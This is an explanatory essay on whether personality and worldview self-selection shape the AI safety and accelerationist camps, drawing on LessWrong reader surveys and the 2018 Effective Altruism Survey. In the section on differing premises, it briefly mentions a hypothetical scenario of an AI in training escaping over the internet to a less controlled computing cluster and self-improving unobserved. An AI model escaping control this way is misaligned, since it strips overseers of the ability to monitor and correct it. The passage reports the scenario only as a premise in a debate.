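# Self-selection by personality and worldview among AI safety advocates and accelerationists

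## What self-selection means and what would show it

Self-selection happens when the people who choose to join a group already differ from those who don't. In 1987 Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations attract people who resemble their current staff, hire similar people and lose those who fit badly, so that colleagues end up alike in personality. This idea is usually called the attraction-selection-attrition model, and Jackson and Chung (2008) discuss it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. The model has some support. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues found that the personality scores of roughly 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations varied with the organisation they belonged to.

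The public argument about advanced AI has produced two movements that disagree on nearly everything. Self-selection might explain part of the disagreement, since each movement may have attracted a different sort of person before anyone weighed the arguments.

People in the AI safety camp believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that preventing this deserves priority. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned this concern into a technical agenda. Members come mainly from three overlapping groups. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a website about reasoning better. Effective altruists try to do the most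 good they can with their money and time. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper hostile to the camp, adopts an earlier description of it as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funders.

Accelerationists believe companies should develop AI as fast as possible with little restriction. Many use the label e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical paper, lists the movement's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets organise a technological society best, and intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google, promoted the idea online as "Beff Jezos". In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist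 Manifesto", which, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, formalised what executives and Twitter users were already saying. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names other sympathisers, including the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and co-founders of the software firms Notion and Intercom, and counts AI safety and effective altruism among the movement's chief adversaries. Founders and investors are the most visible members, but Studio Dirt, going by Twitter profiles, thought that many more of the people with "e/acc" in their names were ordinary users.

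Many people who work on AI belong to neither camp. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes the AI-safety community from an AI-ethics community, which concentrates on the immediate effects of AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers for their views, most did not treat existential threat as the main concern. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) named a wide range of risks as their top concerns.

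### Three claims in one hypothesis

Some effective altruists have turned the suspicion of self-selection on their own side. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a contribution to the movement's online discussions, warns that the arguments for AI risk are more qualitative than members tend to appreciate, and that this is dangerous in combination with selection. The suspicion contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others:

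- A trait makes joining the camp likelier.
- The same trait makes the camp's belief likelier, given the same evidence.
- The trait does not track the truth of the matter.

A researcher can test whether a trait makes people more likely to join a group by measuring the trait before anyone joins and waiting to see who does. *Military training and personality trait development*, by Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, did this with a large sample of German men. Those who had scored lower on agreeableness, neuroticism and openness in high school were more likely to enter the military afterwards. Army life can't have caused that gap, because the men answered the questionnaires before they enlisted. The team tested the men three more times over six years, and WashU's *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* reports that the army also had an influence, since the soldiers' agreeableness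 rose much less than that of men who did civilian service. Selection and later influence therefore both affected the same group, and the study could separate them only because it had the early scores. Studies like this are rare. They take years, and, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man* notes, people who seek out an experience differ from those who don't socially and economically as well as psychologically.

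Surveys of the two AI camps have mostly questioned people once, after they joined. That leaves researchers comparing members with outsiders, and the result depends heavily on which outsiders they choose. Jackson and Chung warn that personality is correlated with occupation, so a study that ignores occupation can mistake an effect of the job for an effect of personality. If a safety group is made up largely of programmers, comparing it with the general public will pick up traits common to programmers, and those differences may disappear when the group is compared with other programmers.

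Even if anxious people join safety groups more often, they might come for the company and hold the same view of AI as everyone else. To show that anxiety also shifts beliefs about AI, a researcher would measure anxiety in people from outside both camps, give them all the same briefing, and see whether the anxious ones then give higher estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses part of this design by comparing opinions before and after one event at Harvard. Testing the claim about traits would also require a personality scale on the first questionnaire and an audience that was not self-selected.

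A rival account explains the disagreement by differences in premises rather than temperament. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of Andreessen and Yudkowsky into premises and looks for where they diverge. Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI in training escapes over the internet to a less controlled computing cluster and improves itself there unobserved. Andreessen also finds the arguments self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky lays out what he takes to be a coherent causal path. If premises like these account for the whole disagreement, there is little left for personality to explain. However, a list of premises doesn't explain why one man found a premise plausible and the other didn't, and temperament could still influence that judgment.

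Selection on a trait need not make a group less reliable. If people who enjoy analysing systems are better at foreseeing what AI will do, a group that attracts them will attract good forecasters. Self-selection gives some reason to doubt a group's views only where the trait is unrelated to being right. To test this, researchers could score old forecasts that have since resolved, such as predictions about the following year's AI systems, and check whether anxious, risk-loving or systemizing people did better than others with the same knowledge of the field. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe has not been resolved, so any test has to rely on accuracy on nearby questions, which may not carry over.

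### Four routes to agreement

In a hypothetical safety group of forty people, nearly all think catastrophe is likely. Four invented people illustrate how the group might have got that way.

Hanna has worried about disasters since childhood, first asteroids and then pandemics. She joins the group because its members worry as she does, and she readily takes up their view of AI. This is selection on traits. Marek, an even-tempered database engineer, reads the arguments at home, accepts them and then looks for others who do. This is selection on belief. Oluchi comes because her flatmate runs the meetings. She has no opinion on AI at first, but after a year of the group's reading and conversation she shares its opinion, which is socialisation. Pete joins with the same views as Marek, but he comes to doubt them, finds the meetings tiring and stops going. His departure is attrition, which makes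 the average member more convinced without changing the mind of anyone who stays.

In practice the routes mix. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a LessWrong post by Noosphere89 (2025), relays the economist Philip Trammell's account of one way selection on belief can combine with attrition. A person hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling she finds them depends on their true strength plus a random error. She stays for the next round if they seem strong and drops out if they seem weak. After a few rounds, most people who know the deep arguments believe the claim, because few others stayed to hear them. If each of five rounds persuades four in five listeners, only a third of the starters accept the whole case, yet most listeners will think that any given dropout left for a bad reason. One commenter added that a movement with a poor argument near the beginning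 may face fewer objections later, because that argument drives off the critics. Another, Raemon, disagreed, saying that four years of reading the critics' replies had shown that they missed the main points, which was a reason to trust the case more. Noosphere89 granted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim but held that the filtering limits how much anyone can learn from it.

If the forty members answered one questionnaire and reported high anxiety and high estimates of catastrophe, their answers would not show which of the four routes had led to them. Hanna's route would produce those answers. Marek's would too if believing in catastrophe has made him tense, and so would Oluchi's if a year of talk about extinction has made her tense. Pete's would if the doubters who left were calmer than the believers who stayed.

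The difficulty goes beyond questionnaires. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the parental question "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" and list reasons why a boy called Ian might say yes about his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller-coasters, which comes from a taste for thrills that also leads them to jump. Or they may both be standing on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was tearing itself apart and jumping was the safer choice. (That last case matters for AI. People can agree about a danger because it is there.)

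Shalizi and Thomas then prove that an observer cannot generally separate influence from the tendency of similar people to associate. Unmeasured traits affect both whom a person befriends and what the person does, so Joey's past behaviour carries information about his friend Ian's traits. It therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour whether or not Joey influences him. Watching the pair over time does not solve the problem, but measuring the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendship does.

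They also show the reverse error. A trait with no effect on a choice can still predict it, if people befriend others who share the trait and the choice spreads by imitation. If systemizers mostly know other systemizers, and a belief about AI happens to start in one of their circles, systemizing will correlate with the belief even though it inclined nobody towards it.

Repeated measurement of traits and beliefs together, beginning before anyone joins, would do much better, though an unmeasured trait could still mislead:

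| Route | What repeated measurement would show |
|---|---|
| Selection on traits | Future members differ in temperament from similar people who never join, even where the two hold the same beliefs at the start |
| Selection on belief | Future members already hold the belief, and temperament adds nothing to the prediction of who joins |
| Socialisation | Members move towards the group's view after joining, faster than similar outsiders do |
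| Attrition | People who leave had, at the previous measurement, lower belief or different traits than people who stay |

### The traits and the statistics

The Big Five is the standard description of personality. *Big Five Personality Profiles in the Norwegian Special Operations Forces* defines openness as imagination and broad interests, conscientiousness as being organised and goal-oriented, extraversion as being outgoing and active, agreeableness as compassion towards others, and neuroticism as a lasting tendency to anxiety and other negative emotion. The reverse of neuroticism is emotional stability. Researchers treat the traits as stable, but scores do shift, mostly between the ages of 20 and 40, when people tend to grow calmer. A group of people in their early twenties might therefore score higher on neuroticism than the adult public only because they are younger.

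Systemizing is the drive to analyse or build rule-governed systems. The concept comes from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who pairs it with empathizing. In *Autism, Empathizing-Systemizing (E-S) Theory, and Pathological Altruism* (2012), he describes autism as involving intact or even strong systemizing together with difficulties in empathy. Surveys often use a substitute measure, the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire of 50 items that each cover one autistic trait. The AQ does not diagnose autism, and it is an imperfect measure of systemizing because a person can score high by finding it hard to switch attention or to see another's point of view. Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, treat autistic people and systemizers as two groups.

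The University of Cambridge gives average AQ scores of 21.6 for men and 19.0 for women, and of 21.9 for people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs and 18.9 for everyone else. A community of programmers could therefore average three points more than people in other jobs because of its members' work alone. Both differences also appeared in a study of 450,395 people, but they are an imperfect comparison group because they selected themselves too. They were viewers who took the test on a British broadcaster's website after a health programme had discussed autism.

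Risk propensity is willingness to accept a chance of loss for a chance of gain. It differs from risk perception, which is how likely a person thinks the loss is. Researchers measure risk propensity by asking people to rate themselves or to choose between gambles.

Scores on any of these scales mean little alone, so researchers compare them with other people's scores. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scores lower. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 places the average member of the higher-scoring group at the 69th percentile of the other group, and a *d* of 0.2 at the 58th, so the groups mostly overlap even when the difference is medium. The choice of comparison group can also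 reverse a finding. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites polls in which 70% of American voters in 2023, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A group in which 60% agreed would seem less concerned than the voters but more concerned than the students.

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures vary together across individuals, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

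Correlations inside a self-selected group need special care because of range restriction. If everyone in a sample scores high on a trait, little variation remains for anything else to go with, and the correlation shrinks. Let *r* be the correlation in the whole population and *u* the standard deviation of the trait in the sample divided by that in the population. If the trait alone decides who enters the sample, the correlation there is

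*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If a trait correlates at 0.4 with belief in AI catastrophe in the general population, the correlation is about 0.25 among the half who score highest on the trait and about 0.18 among the top tenth. So a trait can correlate only weakly with the belief within a camp even if it considerably affected who joined it.

Real groups do narrow in this way. *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, from the Fox School of Business, describes a study of employees at three South Korean companies in which the standard deviation of extraversion and other traits fell over time.

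If people can join a group for either of two reasons, the correlation between those reasons can even change sign within the group. Suppose a group attracts both very anxious people and people persuaded by the arguments that AI is dangerous. Nearly all its calm members will have been persuaded, so they will be more likely than the anxious members to believe in the danger.

### Three popular guesses

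One of three common guesses about who joins which camp is that systemizers become safety advocates. The case for AI risk is a long, abstract argument about how a goal-directed system behaves, and people who like that kind of reasoning are more likely to read to the end. But accelerationists also court people who build systems. DT Next's *The Automation Race* quotes Verdon as saying, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." Systemizing could draw people to AI as a subject without favouring either side, so a fair test has to compare the camps with each other as well as with the public.

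Another guess is that anxious people become safety advocates because they expect danger everywhere and so find the danger from AI credible. If so, the safety camp should score high on neuroticism, and its more neurotic members should give higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe, though range restriction could weaken that correlation. But constant talk of extinction might also drive anxious people away, and their departure would hide this selection.

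The remaining guess is that risk-takers tend to become accelerationists. It is appealing because many of the camp's best-known members founded companies or invest in them. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* explored a similar idea, that people who dislike risk might be less inclined to neglect AI's dangers, by measuring risk aversion in an international sample of 543 people. It linked favourable attitudes to AI with a different trait, the sense of being in control of one's own life, which would fit founders just as well. Even if risk-takers were clearly overrepresented among accelerationists, that would not show whether the trait had shaped their beliefs about AI or only their preferences. Two people can agree that a project has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one is more willing to take the risk.

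## LessWrong reader surveys and the systemizing hypothesis

Readers of LessWrong provide an early test of the hypothesis that systemizers become safety advocates. In 2012 hundreds of them took a test of autistic traits as part of a survey that also included a question about which disaster was most likely to wipe out most of humanity. Some members had already suspected a connection with autism. *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of polls about the site and its neighbours, includes a poll on Asperger's syndrome from May 2010. A member called Roko published the results and asked in the title whether the site was "nerdier than the Math Olympiad".

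Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the 2012 survey and collected 1,195 responses in 23 days. About 89% of respondents were men, and the average age was just under 28. About 38% worked or studied in computing and another 23% in mathematics, engineering or physics. Nearly half had never posted anything on the site. Alexander doubted that he had reached the core of the community, because he knew people who had more or less organised their lives around it but never took the survey. His sample was therefore of the site's readers, only some of whom belonged to the AI safety camp.

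### The autism scores

The 367 readers who reported a score on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) averaged 24.1 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 12.2. According to the online test, the average control subject scored 16.4, and 80% of people with an autism diagnosis scored 32 or more. Fewer than a quarter of the readers scored that high. Alexander concluded that most readers were more autistic than average, if the test's figures could be trusted.

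Whether 24.1 is a high score depends on who else takes the test. The largest set of scores comes from Ruzich, Allison and colleagues (2015), in *Sex and STEM Occupation Predict Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) Scores*, who analysed the British television audience of 450,394 people. The standard deviation in that audience was 8.71, and dividing by it turns each gap into Cohen's *d*:

| Comparison group | Average AQ | Gap to LessWrong readers | *d* |
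|---|---|---|---|
| Control subjects, according to the online test | 16.4 | 7.7 | 0.88 |
| Television audience, everyone | 19.8 | 4.3 | 0.49 |
| Television audience, men | 21.6 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Television audience, science and technology workers | 21.9 | 2.2 | 0.25 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average LessWrong respondent outscored about 81% of the control subjects but only about 60% of the science and technology workers. Most of the difference therefore disappears when respondents are compared with men or with people in technical jobs. Men in technical jobs probably score somewhat higher on average than either men or technical workers as a whole, so comparing LessWrong's mostly male and mostly technical readers with them might shrink the difference further.

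(Using the readers' own standard deviation of 12.2 would lower the first figure from 0.88 to 0.63. But that number looks too large. The middle half of readers scored between 17 and 30, which on a bell curve would imply a standard deviation of about 9.6, so a few extreme or mistyped answers may have inflated it.)

The television audience may also make the gap look too small. The presenters listed symptoms of autism and invited viewers who recognised them to take the test, without asking whether they had a diagnosis. These viewers averaged 19.8, almost three points above the 16.9 that an earlier review had found in people without a diagnosis. Ruzich and colleagues think this is because the audience included autistic people, who average about 35. To explain the whole difference, roughly one viewer in six would have had to be autistic. It seems likelier that the programme also attracted many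 undiagnosed people who recognised some of the symptoms in themselves. If we subtract the full three points from the averages for men and for technical workers, the gaps rise to a *d* of about 0.6.

The plausible range for *d* is therefore about 0.25 to 0.6, and I think the lower end deserves more weight. Only 31% of LessWrong respondents gave an AQ score, and people who already wondered whether they were autistic were presumably more likely to take the test. Volunteers from a television audience are a better comparison than a control group because they also selected themselves. If the other 69% of LessWrong respondents had averaged the same as the men in the television audience, the average for all respondents would have been about 22.3, and the gap between them and those men would have shrunk to a *d* of 0.09.

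Even a real gap in AQ scores would be only indirect evidence about systemizing. There were also no accelerationist scores to compare it with, because the label e/acc did not exist in 2012.

### The personality test

About 450 respondents also took an online Big Five test, which reported percentiles relative to other people who had taken it:

| Trait | Average percentile | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
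| Openness | 60.6 | 65 |
| Conscientiousness | 35.2 | 30 |
| Extraversion | 30.3 | 22 |
| Agreeableness | 41.0 | 38 |
| Neuroticism | 36.6 | 27 |

Taken at face value, these scores fit part of the popular picture of a curious, introverted crowd. The typical respondent was calmer than almost three quarters of test-takers, which contradicts the idea that LessWrong attracts anxious people. Low extraversion could also be a simpler explanation for some of the raised AQ scores, since many AQ questions concern social life and a person can score points on them by disliking parties.

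Alexander didn't trust the results. Several respondents had received confusing scores or scores that differed from those on other tests, and he pointed out that people who take personality tests online are probably an unusual group. Fewer than four in ten respondents reported a score. I would treat the neuroticism figure as weak evidence against the anxiety hypothesis and put almost no weight on the smaller differences. A 2024 survey of alignment researchers addresses the anxiety hypothesis more directly.

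### What readers believed about AI in 2012

The survey's respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5%. Unfriendly AI, the community's term for a powerful AI with goals harmful to people, came third with 13.5%, five votes ahead of nuclear war.

This is a surprisingly low figure for a site Yudkowsky founded. It probably understates how worried readers were, because someone who thought AI nearly as dangerous as a pandemic would still have to choose the pandemic, and others may have expected AI to become dangerous only after 2100. But the donation figures also suggest limited concern. At least three quarters of those who answered the question had given nothing in the past year to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation for work on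 AI risk, or to its offshoot CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning.

So in 2012 most readers can't have come to LessWrong because they already thought AI was the greatest danger. About 22% had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, an earlier blog, and another 22% had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. Another 24% came through links on other blogs and 12% through friends. If selection made the readership more receptive to the case for AI risk, it was probably for a taste for this sort of writing and reasoning. That would fit the systemizing hypothesis, although a taste for long arguments is not the same as systemizing, and nobody measured it.

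Alexander found a different pattern that may matter more. One cluster of beliefs looked like science fiction and included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), radical life extension, aliens, the idea that we live in a simulation, and catastrophic risk. Perhaps the relevant trait is a willingness to take strange technological possibilities seriously, which a person can have without being much of a systemizer. But accelerationists also take them seriously, so this trait might better explain who thinks about advanced AI at all than which side they take.

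### Time on the site

Readers who had been on LessWrong longer gave a somewhat higher probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. They gave somewhat lower probabilities to the existence of God and of aliens elsewhere in the universe. Earlier surveys had shown similar correlations. Alexander did not report one for AI risk, but the same question applies about how such a correlation would arise.

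Socialisation is the obvious explanation for veterans' stronger belief in many-worlds. Yudkowsky argues for it in the Sequences, the site's long core series of essays, and people who stay longer have had more time to read them. Alexander also checked whether knowing physics explained the belief. Respondents who could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, against 51.3% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that veterans believed in many-worlds simply because they knew more physics, though being able to solve one equation is a crude measure of expertise.

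Attrition could produce the same correlation if readers who found many-worlds silly tended to leave. Turnover was high. Alexander estimated that about 300 of the 1,200 respondents were new that year, and lurkers came and went much faster than people who wrote posts. The earliest readers may also have differed from later ones from the start, since they came from a blog rather than a Harry Potter story. Alexander's respondents were anonymous, so he couldn't separate these explanations by following individuals from one year to the next.

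The same difficulty came up in the 2024 survey. Among respondents who had attended a full workshop or at least one class at CFAR, 37% were very comfortable with a planning technique taught there, compared with 11% of those who had done neither. A reader asked whether the workshops had made people comfortable with the technique or had attracted people who already were. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser of the recent surveys, agreed that he couldn't tell and added a warning to the results. The sample also included only 19 attendees.

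### Are long-standing readers better judges?

The LessWrong surveys also offer a little evidence on whether committed members have better judgment than other people. In 2012 Alexander asked respondents to guess the mathematician Thomas Bayes's birth year to within 20 years and state their confidence. Among those who were about 50% confident, only 17% were right. He had hoped that casual readers were responsible, but respondents with at least two years in the community and a record of well-received contributions did just as badly. He wondered whether it was simply a bad question, which is possible, and a single history question is a weak test of judgment.

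Screwtape later scored answers to half a dozen questions from the 2023 census. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 80 people who answered every question averaged 0.213. Those who had read nearly all the Sequences averaged 0.212, and those with more than five years in the community averaged 0.202. Screwtape rightly did not trust these differences, given how few people and questions there were.

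One question was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. The median respondent put the chance at 60%, and the company released it in August 2025, so the forecast erred mildly toward expecting AI too soon. The scoring did not show whether systemizing or anxious readers did better than the rest.

### The later censuses

Participation peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and then collapsed. Screwtape revived the survey as an annual census, and *2022 Survey Results* covers his first attempt, with 186 respondents. The readers in his censuses resembled those of 2012 in some ways and had changed a good deal in others:

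| | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,195 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Men | 89% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Work or study in AI | 3% | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Had read nearly all the Sequences | 25% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| Liberal | 36% | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| Libertarian | 30% | 34% | 25% | 28% |
| Consequentialist | 62% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 74% | 70% | 67% | 64% |

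The steadiest figure is the share of consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. They made up a little over three fifths of respondents each time, even though many of the individuals had changed. In 2023, 65% said they had never taken an earlier census. Either the site keeps attracting consequentialists or it converts newcomers fairly quickly. The first seems more likely to me because the share barely moved while the site's subject matter changed, but the censuses can't rule out the second.

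Consequentialism could affect how people respond to AI without affecting how dangerous they think it is. If two people both see a 5% chance of extinction, the one who adds up outcomes may decide that even this risk outweighs most other problems, while the one who starts from duties to people alive now may still put poverty first. A community full of consequentialists might therefore agree more on priorities than on probabilities. But consequentialism wouldn't necessarily separate that community from accelerationists, whose argument about growth also appeals to results.

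Politics doesn't divide the camps neatly either. Self-described conservatives never made up more than 5% of respondents, but between a quarter and a third called themselves libertarians, even though accelerationists claim to be the side of free markets. The labels changed over the years, so small changes in the table mean little. *2022 Survey Results*, which includes more detailed questions, shows a similar mixture. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents averaged 4.1 in favour of open immigration and 4.2 in favour of abortion rights, but leaned slightly towards lower taxes.

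Expectations about AI moved much more. The censuses ask when the singularity will occur, roughly the point at which machine intelligence begins to transform the world beyond recognition. The median answer was 2043 in 2022, and 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. In 2016, three quarters of respondents had given a later date than the 2022 median. Screwtape thought AI progress in the intervening years was a natural explanation, and I agree that it must be a large part of it. But the share of respondents who worked or studied in AI had also grown, from 3% in 2012 to 18% in 2022. People who expect AI soon have more reason to work in it and to visit a site that discusses it.

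Estimates of the risk of catastrophe seem to have risen as well. In 2012 the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that killed more than 90% of people, which implies a 20% risk. In 2024 the median estimate of the risk was 30%. The results for 2022 and 2023 are hard to use because the question's heading contradicted its text, and some people may have answered it backwards. These figures cover every kind of catastrophe, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

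By 2023, LessWrong had come to focus heavily on AI alignment. When its staff asked that year whether this had been good for the world, respondents rated it 6.7 out of 10 on average. In 2024, 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said they sort of were. Selection on belief is more plausible for people who joined recently than for the readers of 2012, because the newer members could have come to the site specifically for AI. Still, the Harry Potter story and Alexander's blogs remained the two largest sources of referrals in 2024, and only 5% of respondents had come through an effective altruism site.

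The later respondents are also less typical of the site's users. In 2024, 27% had written a front-page post, and Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of users in general. His censuses probably describe committed members better than casual readers. If so, comparing them with the 2012 survey exaggerates some changes, such as the rise in the share who had read the Sequences.

None of the three censuses included the AQ or a Big Five test. The closest measure was a set of self-ratings in the 2023 census, on scales from 1 to 7. Respondents averaged 5.4 for how far they identified as rationalist, 4.1 for contrarian and 3.1 for risk-neutral. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say whether those averages are high or low. The same census asked how far people agreed that claims of an imminent end of the world are always exaggerated. The average was 2.6 out of 5, slightly on the side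 of disagreement, but at least a quarter of these fairly committed readers chose 4 or 5, which indicates agreement.

Screwtape opened the next census in December 2025. In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he planned to close it on 8 January and publish an analysis later that month, but as of June 2026 LessWrong's index listed the questionnaire and no results. The results may not help much with the systemizing hypothesis, because none of the sixteen sections planned in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) was about personality or mental health.

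Alexander's own readers are a much larger group. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, overlaps heavily with LessWrong. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) draws on 5,975 responses, with about 13% of respondents calling themselves rationalists and another 44% saying they sort of were. The post gives no figures for autism, personality or AI risk, but it does give a reason not to judge a community by its most vocal members. Comments under his articles had given Alexander the impression that his readers wanted harsh punishments for crime, yet 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The people who write about AI doom on LessWrong could differ from their readers in a similar way.

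### The missing cross-tabulation

Alexander's 2012 results do not compare readers' scores for autism, anxiety or personality with their beliefs about AI. The results of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses could not include this comparison because Screwtape had not measured the traits.

Alexander released the answers of 1,067 respondents to the 2012 survey, which allows a rough comparison of AQ scores between readers who named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe and those who named something else. But only 160 people named AI, and if 31% of them gave an AQ score, that group would contain about 50 people. A difference smaller than a *d* of about 0.3 would then be hard to distinguish from chance. In a survey the size of Astral Codex Ten's, comparing a tenth of respondents with the rest could detect a difference of about 0.1.

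Range restriction would probably not hide a correlation between AQ scores and belief in AI risk, because AQ scores varied at least as much among LessWrong's readers as in the television audience. If a larger survey with a similar spread found no correlation, that would be evidence against the idea that systemizing makes people believe in AI risk.

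## The 2018 Effective Altruism Survey and the link between personality and cause

The effective altruism movement's annual survey for 2018 allows a comparison that LessWrong's surveys do not. It had questions about personality and about which causes deserved priority, and one of those causes was reducing the risk from AI. Researchers can therefore check whether effective altruists differ in temperament from other people, and whether those who care most about AI differ from the rest.

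*EA Survey 2018 Series* (Whetstone, 2018) reports that 3,537 people took the survey, of whom 2,607 gave valid answers and called themselves effective altruists. Two thirds of this group were men, half were in their twenties, and the median age was 28. The organisers mostly reached people who already followed the movement's websites and newsletters, so the sample was not random. The personality questions came in an "Extra Credit" section at the end, and only 1,602 people answered any of them. The call for respondents, *Please take the 2018 effective altruism survey*, had invited people to skip this section.

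Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, published the results in 2024. It had delayed publication for six years to do more pressing work, until new surveys by other people revived interest in the subject.

The section measured the Big Five with the Ten Item Personality Inventory, ten pairs of adjectives with two pairs for each trait. For neuroticism, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well "anxious, easily upset" described them, and then "calm, emotionally stable", which was scored in reverse. The inventory takes about a minute, but two items measure a trait only roughly. Other scales measured enjoyment of thinking, empathy, and the tendency to hold out for the best option.

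### Calmer than other young men

The average neuroticism score was 3.12 out of 7. This number is hard to interpret on its own because women tend to score higher than men. Suppose men in the general public average 3.3 and women 3.9, which makes 3.6 overall. A group that is two thirds male would then average 3.5 even if every member were typical for their sex, so it would look slightly calmer than the public only because it has more men. Effective altruists are also young, which raises their average, and it isn't clear which bias is larger.

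Rethink Priorities therefore compared men and women in each age group with norms for the same age and sex. Men scored lower on neuroticism than the norm at ages 21 to 30 (*d* = 0.39) and 31 to 40 (*d* = 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist in the younger group of men scored lower on neuroticism than about 65% of men his age in the comparison group. (The published confidence interval for the younger men is 0.255 to 0.421. The estimate should lie near the middle of the interval, so the upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.521.) Rethink Priorities reported no similar difference for women, who were fewer and whose averages were less certain.

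Men in their twenties were also a little more conscientious than the norm (*d* = 0.18). This difference may only reflect who responded, since conscientious people are presumably more likely to complete an optional section at the end of a long survey. One reader of the results noted that most of the gaps were a quarter of a point or less on the seven-point scale, and thought only the gap in male neuroticism was likely to matter in practice.

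These results count against the guess that anxious people are more likely to join effective altruism. They agree with the 2012 LessWrong test, but a smaller 2024 survey, run alongside one of alignment researchers, found higher neuroticism among effective altruists. The 2018 norms may not represent the public, because they came from an online study of musical taste whose participants were also volunteers and may have been more anxious than average.

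A reader suggested that the movement might put anxious people off because members are expected to tolerate risk, many of its jobs depend on short-term grants, and constantly asking whether one's work does enough good is more stressful than assuming it does. He compared effective altruism to air-traffic control, a stressful job that probably attracts calm people. If he is right, observers who expected effective altruists to be anxious may have confused the stress of being in the movement with the temperament of the people who join it.

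Rethink Priorities doubted that membership had much effect on whether people described themselves as "anxious, easily upset", but it could not tell whether calm people were joining or anxious people were leaving. Repeating the personality questions might have settled this, but by 2024 no later EA Survey had included them, because space was short and the movement's organisations had more use for other questions.

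The 2018 data allow a comparison between casual and committed members. About 250 respondents volunteered for more than five hours a week, and they scored slightly lower on neuroticism than the whole sample, though the difference could be chance. Members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, hardly differed from everyone else. There is therefore no sign here that committed members are more anxious than casual ones. The volunteers' lower scores are only weak evidence that they are calmer, because people who give more of their time may also describe themselves more favourably.

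### A taste for thinking

Effective altruists stood out much more clearly on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. They averaged 4.35 out of 5 on four statements such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me", and the most common response to each was the highest possible. Their average was well above those in samples of the American and British public. Men tend to score higher on the scale, but Rethink Priorities thought the gap was too large for the surplus of men to fully explain.

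A later study by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, supports that judgment. It compared 119 effective altruists with 176 demographically similar people from the general population. The effective altruists scored higher on need for cognition, which measures enjoyment of effortful thinking, and did better on word problems whose obvious answer is wrong. The study also tested 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. Their need for cognition was about the same as the general population's, so this trait seems to be linked to effective altruism rather than to unusual generosity. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, describes a similar result for people who have signed the movement's best-known giving pledge.

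Need for cognition is close to the taste for long arguments that may have drawn readers to LessWrong. But a person can enjoy thinking hard about novels or history without being a systemizer, and the 2018 survey did not include the Autism-Spectrum Quotient.

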